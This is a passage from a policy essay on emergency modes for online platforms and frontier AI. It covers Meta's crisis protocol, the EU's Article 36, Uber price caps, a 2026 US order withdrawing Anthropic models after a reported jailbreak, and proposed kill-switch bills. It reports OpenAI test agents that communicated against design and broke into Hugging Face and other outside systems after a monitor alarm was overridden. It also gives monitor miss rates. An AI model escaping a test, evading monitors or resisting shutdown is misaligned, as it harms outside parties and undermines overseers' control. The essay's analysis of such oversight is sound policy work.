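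Some of Meta's ordinary measures, which needed no crisis declaration, were much faster. Fact-checkers rated several posts that misnamed the attacker as "false", and Meta reduced the visibility of these posts within hours of their appearance. However, this reached only some of the false claims. Meta has since begun to replace fact-checkers in the US with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. The Oversight Board cited research on a similar system at X during the riots, which found that only one of 1,060 posts by five accounts that spread false information received a note.

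### A proposal for an automatic trigger

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta choose core criteria that would activate the protocol immediately when met, in effect replacing a list that staff can interpret as they like with an automatic trigger. It also wanted Meta to reassess the measures throughout a crisis, so that those introduced quickly would not become fixed.

In a June 2025 update to *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), Meta promised to look into the Oversight Board's recommendation to add criteria for immediately activating its crisis protocol. In the appendix to its March 2026 progress report, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta marked the recommendation "No Further Action". It did not expect to add such criteria, and argued that the protocol already balanced speed and consistency with the flexibility to adapt. Meta was still working on a related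 recommendation to have reviewers escalate posts that could lead to imminent violence, and had finished the internal instructions for doing so. Meta's staff therefore still decide when to activate the protocol.

The UK case is awkward for Meta's argument because flexible judgement took a week, although flexibility is a reasonable aim when crises vary more than falls in the S&P 500 do. Fixed criteria could have been met on 30 July, for example an attack on a place of worship on the same day that police deny a viral rumour about a killing, but such criteria are easy to write after the event. The number of user reports is the best candidate among Meta's own signals, but on 6 January 2021 reports would probably have crossed a threshold only once the violence was starting. A rule that reacts to events outside the platform could act earlier but would also produce more false alarms. These would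 matter little if activation only added human reviewers. They would matter more if it removed more posts automatically, because some of those posts would be legitimate comments on immigration or policing.

### An active crisis and unchanged models

Declaring a crisis quickly doesn't ensure that the software changes. Israel had been designated under the protocol since the attacks of 7 October 2023, and Meta designated Iran at the start of the two countries' 12-day war in June 2025. On 15 June, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, supposedly in Haifa, Israel. The video closely resembled one that the news agency AFP had identified as AI-generated. The post received more than 700,000 views.

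The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a decision from March 2026, found that Meta should have labelled a video as high-risk AI content. Six users had reported the post, nine times in all, but Meta's software did not send it to a human reviewer. Another program put it in the queue for fact-checkers the same day, but they never reached it. Meta told the Board that activating its crisis protocol had not changed automated moderation, so the software had judged the video with its usual models and thresholds. Meta investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board's questions, and then disabled three of them for offences such as misrepresenting their identity.

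So in this case the declared mode applied to Meta's staff and hardly at all to its models. Facebook's 2020 settings had gone further by changing how the ranking software treated every post. The difference matters most when volume is high, since a few more specialists can't read millions of extra posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta to add funding to the protocol for early, active detection of misinformation likely to cause violence, so that Meta would not have to wait for outside partners to flag it.

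Israel's designation had also lasted 20 months by then. A long war may justify that, but after that long a crisis mode becomes normal for the people working under it and is a weak signal that something new has happened.

### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

Facebook and Meta decided for themselves when conditions were abnormal. Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, lets a public authority make that decision. Article 36 applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

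A crisis exists under the law, as set out in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or in significant parts of it. The law's preamble mentions wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. The procedure has several steps:

1. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national regulators and has the Commission as its chair, recommends action.
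2. The Commission decides whether to act, and which platforms its decision covers. It must publish the decision.
3. Each platform has to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take effective and proportionate measures against this, and report on them.
4. The measures end after three months at most, unless the Commission extends them, on the European Board's recommendation, by up to three more.

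The platform chooses the measures, which can include changes to recommendation software, advertising or moderation, or prominent display of official information. If the Commission finds them ineffective, it can require the platform to review them, but Article 36 doesn't let it dictate a ranking setting or shut a service down. Some laws and bills on AI models would provide a shutdown power.

The three-month limit is a much firmer exit rule than Facebook's or Meta's. But Article 36 sets no deadline for the European Board or the Commission, so the law could be slow to start, and platforms would then need time to choose and test their measures. The law might suit a pandemic or a long war, but would hardly suit a nine-day riot. A riot in one country also might not count as a threat to "significant parts" of the EU.

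The main objection to the crisis mechanism is that it gives the Commission too much power. The first version would have let the Commission declare a crisis by itself, with no limit on how long the measures lasted. After criticism, lawmakers gave the European Board a role and added time limits. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* argues that the Commission still has a great deal of power, mainly because the definitions are vague and the duties require effort rather than clear results. If the Commission presses platforms to change what people see during a war, it could reduce lawful criticism along with propaganda. Platforms that are unsure what will satisfy the Commission may remove too much content.

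Vague terms are also useful, since nobody can list every future crisis. The trading halts and grid relays used thresholds because prices and frequency are easy to measure, but there is no such number for a threat to public security. If the definition has to stay broad, the other safeguards matter more, such as publishing the decision and letting it expire. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) drew lessons from existing protocols for violent extremism and recommended safeguards for fundamental rights under the new law.

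The Commission has probably never used Article 36. It would have had to publish any decision, and none appears to be public. It could have considered using the article when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, about six weeks after Article 36 began to apply to the largest platforms. Within days, it used its ordinary powers to send X a formal request for information. In November 2025, two years after Article 36 took effect, a commissioner said that the Commission and the European Board were still preparing a protocol for incidents and crises, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The protocol is meant to improve coordination when someone manipulates information on a large scale.

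### A cap on Uber's prices

Uber's software raises fares when more people request rides than nearby drivers can serve. Higher fares lead some passengers to wait and some drivers to come. On a Saturday night this works reasonably well. In a hurricane the software detects the same combination of many requests and few cars, and raises fares for people who may be trying to get to safety. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Uber charged about twice its normal fares.

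New York law bans "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods and services during an "abnormal disruption of the market", which covers events such as storms, power failures and civil disorder. The law gives no figure, and a court decides afterwards whether a price was too high, so software can't apply the standard. In July 2014, Uber and the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, agreed on a rule that software could apply. During such a disruption, Uber would keep its prices within the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days.

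Suppose Uber's highest fares in the last 60 days were 4, 3.5 and 3 times the normal fare, each on a different day, and the highest on any other day was 2.5 times. If a blizzard shuts the subway and the software calculates a fare of 6 times normal, Uber can charge only 2.5 times. A ride that normally costs $20 would cost $50 instead of $120.

Under the rule, the pricing software runs as usual below a ceiling based on its own prices in ordinary times. The calculation leaves out the three highest days so that one exceptional night doesn't raise the ceiling. The software doesn't have to recognise a blizzard, but someone still has to decide that the disruption has begun. That is easy when a governor declares a state of emergency, but less clear when the disruption is a sudden local event.

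Economists' usual objection to price caps applies here. If fares can't rise past the cap, fewer drivers may go out in a blizzard, and some passengers who would have paid $120 get no ride. How much this matters depends on whether drivers respond to higher fares when the roads are dangerous. The cap lets fares rise well above normal, so it keeps some of the incentive to drive.

In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and Uber's fares there rose to as much as four times normal as people tried to leave. New York's agreement did not apply in Australia. Uber first defended the higher fares as a way to bring in more drivers, then made rides out of the area free and refunded people who had already paid.

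## Two emergency stops of frontier AI in 2026

New York's agreement with Uber limits a program that keeps running, but in two emergencies in the summer of 2026, people cut off frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both for everyone. A month later Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, shut out a swarm of AI agents without knowing that they came from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nobody had shown any harm in the first case, but both count as AI incidents, so neither tests an emergency mode declared for an external crisis.

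### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, has *classifiers*, smaller AI programs that screen requests and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend computer systems.

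Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, night | Amazon shares its report with officials |
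| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for a list of organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
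| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |

According to a source at Anthropic, the call took place at 1 p.m. and the caller gave no details beyond a "national security threat".

The written order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason for the restrictions and applied "until further notice". The licence requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

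The government could move this quickly because it used an existing power. US export rules let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule would need (Lawfare). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

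Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department's export-control power covered the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, is not an export. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every country. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned. The Commerce Department had stretched an existing power rather than wait for lawmakers to grant a new one, as EU bank supervisors had done in 2020, and this saved months but left the order open to challenge in court.

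### Why everyone lost access

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans also lost access, as did organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their own networks.

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to customers as a fallback, but switching to them took some work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that sent requests to the suspended models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically, and to check their contracts and industry rules before rerouting those requests.

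A rule about nationality was also a poor match for the danger, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The government was worried about a particular kind of request, but export law let it restrict access only by nationality. An order to block risky requests from everybody would have left most uses of Fable 5 unaffected.

Fable 5's classifiers already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, which is part of what such an order would need. Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. If Anthropic had prepared a stricter setting in advance, such as one that sent anything resembling security work to Opus 4.8, the government could have demanded that setting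 on 12 June. Officials might still have rejected it, since the jailbreak had just defeated the existing classifiers. But with no intermediate setting and 90 minutes to comply, the only choices were to leave the models running or switch them off.

### The disputed evidence

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical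 facts".

Anthropic later tested its claim. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Amazon's report also contained one working demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, and the government has not published its evidence.

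Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 security executives and experts also supported Anthropic in an open letter.

A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the warning as an isolated case when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. The complaint is reasonable, because officials had asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they ordered one, and a company that pauses its own model can decide how to bring it back. But there was no quick independent test between Amazon's call and the order. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, did examine Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the talks. Trying the reported technique on a few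 weaker models first might have settled the main dispute within hours.

### An order without an exit rule

On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The models returned for a different reason. After daily talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had made "significant progress", and he dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

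He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, which ended the declared mode. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future ones and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the licence requirement with another letter if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

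Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return, in which each step depends on evidence. But the government and the company worked out the steps in private while the models were off. For 18 days, customers could not know how long the outage would last, so they had no good basis for deciding whether to rebuild their products around a competitor's model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes paying customers going elsewhere during the outage.

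An expiry date would have helped even if the government had extended the order. Under a seven-day limit, like the one in the invented bank run, Lutnick would have had to renew the order on 19 June and again on 26 June, and each time he could have explained why the danger remained. An order with an expiry date might lapse through neglect before anyone has fixed the problem, but officials who were talking to the company every day were unlikely to forget to renew it.

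### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table shows when each company learned of the problem.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
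| Around late May | OpenAI | A team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by agents. Staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 9 July | Hugging Face | The intrusion begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The security team cuts network access, which ends the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI gets in touch |
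| 19 July | OpenAI | It links an attack on its own systems to the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that this has already happened and realises that its own agents were the attackers |

The first two rows come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the intrusion dates come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The last steps come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

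OpenAI's monitor raised a correct alarm 12 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Self-detection worked, but the people who received the alarm didn't stop the test. Stopping it would have done little harm, because it was an internal evaluation that no customers depended on.

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort the company's security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend and were active for about four and a half days in all. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

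The security team could shut the attackers out without knowing who they were. Similarly, pilots with unreliable airspeed can set a safe nose angle and thrust before they know which instrument has failed. But a victim that shuts attackers out protects only itself. OpenAI's agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Hugging Face couldn't ask OpenAI to stop all the agents because it didn't know they were OpenAI's. If both companies had reported their alarms to one place, somebody might have connected them before 20 July.

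Hugging Face also ran into other companies' safeguards when it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The providers blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It had no way to tell the providers that it was in an emergency and needed different rules. The attack was a crisis outside the commercial models, and their ordinary settings hindered the people dealing with it. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had similarly taken Mythos 5 away from network defenders.

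### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since rebuilt its response system, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor reads the agents' *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it acts, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

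The most important change is that activity now stops after an alarm unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the alarm was real, but the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is harder to assess because the company built the monitors after it knew what the attack looked like.

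OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to analyse the incident, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent review therefore does not cover the decision of 27 June, and the public account of the earlier warnings relies on OpenAI's own report.

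Figures from Anthropic give some idea of how often such monitors miss attacks. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had run its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of them every time and never caught 20, so a single run must have caught between 23% and 47%. With a miss rate of 53% to 77% and an intrusion as long as the one at Hugging Face, the earlier formula gives an outside declaration between 57 and 83 hours to arrive and still result in less harm than relying on the monitor. That is a generous limit, but an outsider would have had to know that the agents were OpenAI's, which even OpenAI did not know.

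OpenAI (2026) also set out wider changes in its technical report on the incident, including tighter network controls around its research systems, regular automated security tests and a more centralised process for responding to incidents. A central process could help with warnings like those OpenAI received before the breach, when one team noticed the agents' behaviour in May and on-call staff assessed the alarm in June.

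### Speed, evidence and scope

The government was faster than either company. The worldwide shutdown came about a day after Amazon's report and less than five hours after the written order. Hugging Face needed four and a half days from the start of the intrusion, and OpenAI's agents kept going for 16 days after its own monitor flagged them. But the government had an easier task. Amazon had given it a finished report, while nobody at Hugging Face had a report that named the attacker. Anthropic also controlled access to both models, so one letter was enough to shut down every copy.

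OpenAI had stronger evidence of a problem than the government did, but took less action. On 27 June, OpenAI had a confirmed case of agents misbehaving and let one internal test continue. On 12 June, the government had a disputed report about what a model might help someone do, and its order cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Yet a weak signal should be enough to justify pausing an internal test, because a mistaken pause delays one team by a few hours. Withdrawing a public model by mistake interrupts the work of everyone who relies on it, which justifies at least a few hours of independent testing first.

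## Who could declare an AI emergency: laws and bills

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export rules to stop Anthropic's newest models because no federal law dealt with stopping an AI model. Members of Congress have since proposed such laws, and a panel of experts has advised California to adopt its own. Nearly all of these proposals respond to AI incidents, and few would help in an external crisis that makes many AI systems fail together.

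### The proposals side by side

Two U.S. House bills would give the power to a cabinet secretary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the homeland security secretary act after an incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary act before any harm occurs. In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

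California's proposal comes from the state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Gavin Newsom's office summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The EU's AI Act, which is already law, lets authorities take dangerous AI products off the market.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Duration | Appeal | Status |
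|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident "has occurred" | Homeland security secretary | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown | No limit | To the secretary within 48 hours, to a court within 60 days | House bill, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing by the department, court review of final orders | House bill, July 2026 |
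| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | State officials | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Until the danger has passed | A court can suspend the order | Not binding, November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company's own judgement | The developer | The company's kill switch | Up to the company | Not applicable | Fast track blocked, September 2026 |
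| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | National authorities | Correction, withdrawal or recall | No fixed limit | Through the courts | Law since 2024 |

Both House bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They are unlikely to pass by then. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that lawmakers couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the House was about to leave for a break until after the November elections.

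### An order after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after determining that one of these had occurred:

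- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

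Only the second item requires harm. A coding agent that changes a safety setting without permission to finish its task could fit the last one, even if it does no damage. The secretary's response must be proportionate, so nobody could lawfully shut down a major model over one such agent. But agents misbehave in small ways often enough that the secretary could probably find a listed incident whenever there was a reason to look.

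The list would still not have covered the June order. Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but no model had concealed anything, escaped or caused damage.

It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face's computers. The government could argue that the test environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it, and OpenAI could reply that the bill also exempts other structured testing, which it doesn't define. The sponsors' text is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face ended the intrusion, so they can't have written it with that case in mind. An exemption for tests makes sense because developers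 need to be able to provoke bad behaviour safely, but it should end when a system affects anyone outside the test.

The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder settings for use when there is credible evidence of a risk:

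- slowing the system down, or limiting its users or computing power;
- disabling one capability;
- moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

Settings like these would have provided the intermediate option that was missing on 12 June. But the secretary only has to consider them, so the final regulations could leave them out.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, along with its operating records. It must also tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them. The government must check that the company has complied.

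The company then has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day, which would come to $360 million over the 18 days of the June shutdown.

The bill has no expiry date and does not require the secretary to lift the order when the danger ends. The secretary could leave a model switched off indefinitely by doing nothing, and the company would have to convince a court that this was unlawful. Lawmakers could fix this flaw with a single sentence. The June order had the same flaw.

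### An order before the harm

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is much more detailed. It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, its release or its use inside the company if any of these presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A risk is catastrophic under the bill if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

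- by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and "imminent" means present or impending. The order can cover internal use, so OpenAI's evaluation would not have been exempt, but the secretary would still have had to find that the agents could do damage on that scale.

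The definition would also have changed the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so the output of eight rival models would not qualify for that exclusion. Anthropic might have done better to argue that a few minor, known flaws could hardly cause $1 billion of damage.

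An order starts as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The table shows the longest an order could last without renewal if the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

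| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the department to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

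A company that asks for the hearing on day 1 gets a decision by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38 unless the secretary has made it final. The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Officials can issue another provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

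Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift all or part of it when those conditions are met, or when the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore restore a model to some users or for some purposes while keeping the rest of the order in force, which partly provides the staged return that Perez found almost entirely missing from 40 instruments. An order can also depend on whether a model has particular safeguards, so the secretary could have restricted Fable 5 only until Anthropic installed a better classifier.

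One weakness is that a court can't review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. An order like the one in June, which ended after 18 days, might therefore never come before a judge. The company's quickest formal remedy is to ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. If Anthropic had asked on 12 June, the answer would have been due on 26 June, the day the department allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations. The procedure would then have been no faster than the private talks.

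The secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so customers might still not learn why a model had become unavailable. Requiring a public summary that omits technical details that could help attackers would let customers plan.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export letters for that purpose. The government could still use another power by giving a different reason, such as espionage, but a company could sue if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause would also create a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both House bills. Homeland security orders under that act would usually rest on a fear of further harm, and the act doesn't contain the express reference to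 section 8 that the FRONTIER Act would require.

### California's backstop

Newsom ordered the work that led to California's proposal in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security measures. The order revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

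The proposed power would be a backstop for when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, says it would also apply when a company is unable to do so. Companies would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare procedures for shutting down training, autonomous agents and user access, and independent experts would test these procedures regularly.

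To issue an emergency order, California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its guidance.

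Court review could come sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and neither House bill has an equivalent to the investigation afterwards. That investigation resembles those that follow air crashes, except that the state government would be examining its own order. But "until the danger has passed" is a weaker limit than a fixed end date, because the people who declared the danger also decide when it is over.

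California's use of its power could affect customers everywhere. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. In June, Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, and a company might find it just as hard to switch off a model only in California.

California has no such power. Its existing law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and set up reporting of serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

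The FRONTIER Act could weaken California's plan without directly changing the state's shutdown power. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 as one of the laws the clause targets. Those subjects don't include emergency shutdowns, and the rule that makes section 8 the only route applies only to federal officials. California might therefore keep the authority to stop a model but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to do so.

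### Leaving the decision with companies or product regulators

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill. This required every senator's agreement, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

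Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable, but the computing power and revenue thresholds in the House bills already address much of it. A more serious problem with Kennedy's approach is that a company can have both a switch and an alarm and still carry on, as OpenAI did on 27 June.

The EU's AI Act works more like a product-safety law. If a national authority finds that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 lets it order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the national market. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Article 79's deadline of up to three weeks suits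 a faulty product better than an attack in progress.

### Should the government hold the switch?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law guarantees that the biggest AI companies can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, defends the bill by comparing a shutdown switch to a car's brakes. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. The comparison supports a duty to build a switch, but it is less useful for deciding who should control it, because in a car the driver controls the brakes.

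The better argument for public authority is that a company bears most of the loss from stopping its own model, while strangers bear much of the harm if it doesn't. A government can weigh both. The government has already shown that it will act without a special law. The FRONTIER Act would grant it the power to intervene but also limit that power by requiring reasons, a deadline and a hearing, so people who fear political abuse have grounds to prefer the Act to the current situation.

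That fear is justified, because a cabinet secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help its competitor. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary decide even if the department's AI security chief disagrees, and a court can overturn a final order only on narrow grounds, such as arbitrariness. At the hearing, though, the secretary has to show the evidence and prove that it is adequate. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only a report to Congress, and the company's first appeal is to the official who gave the order.

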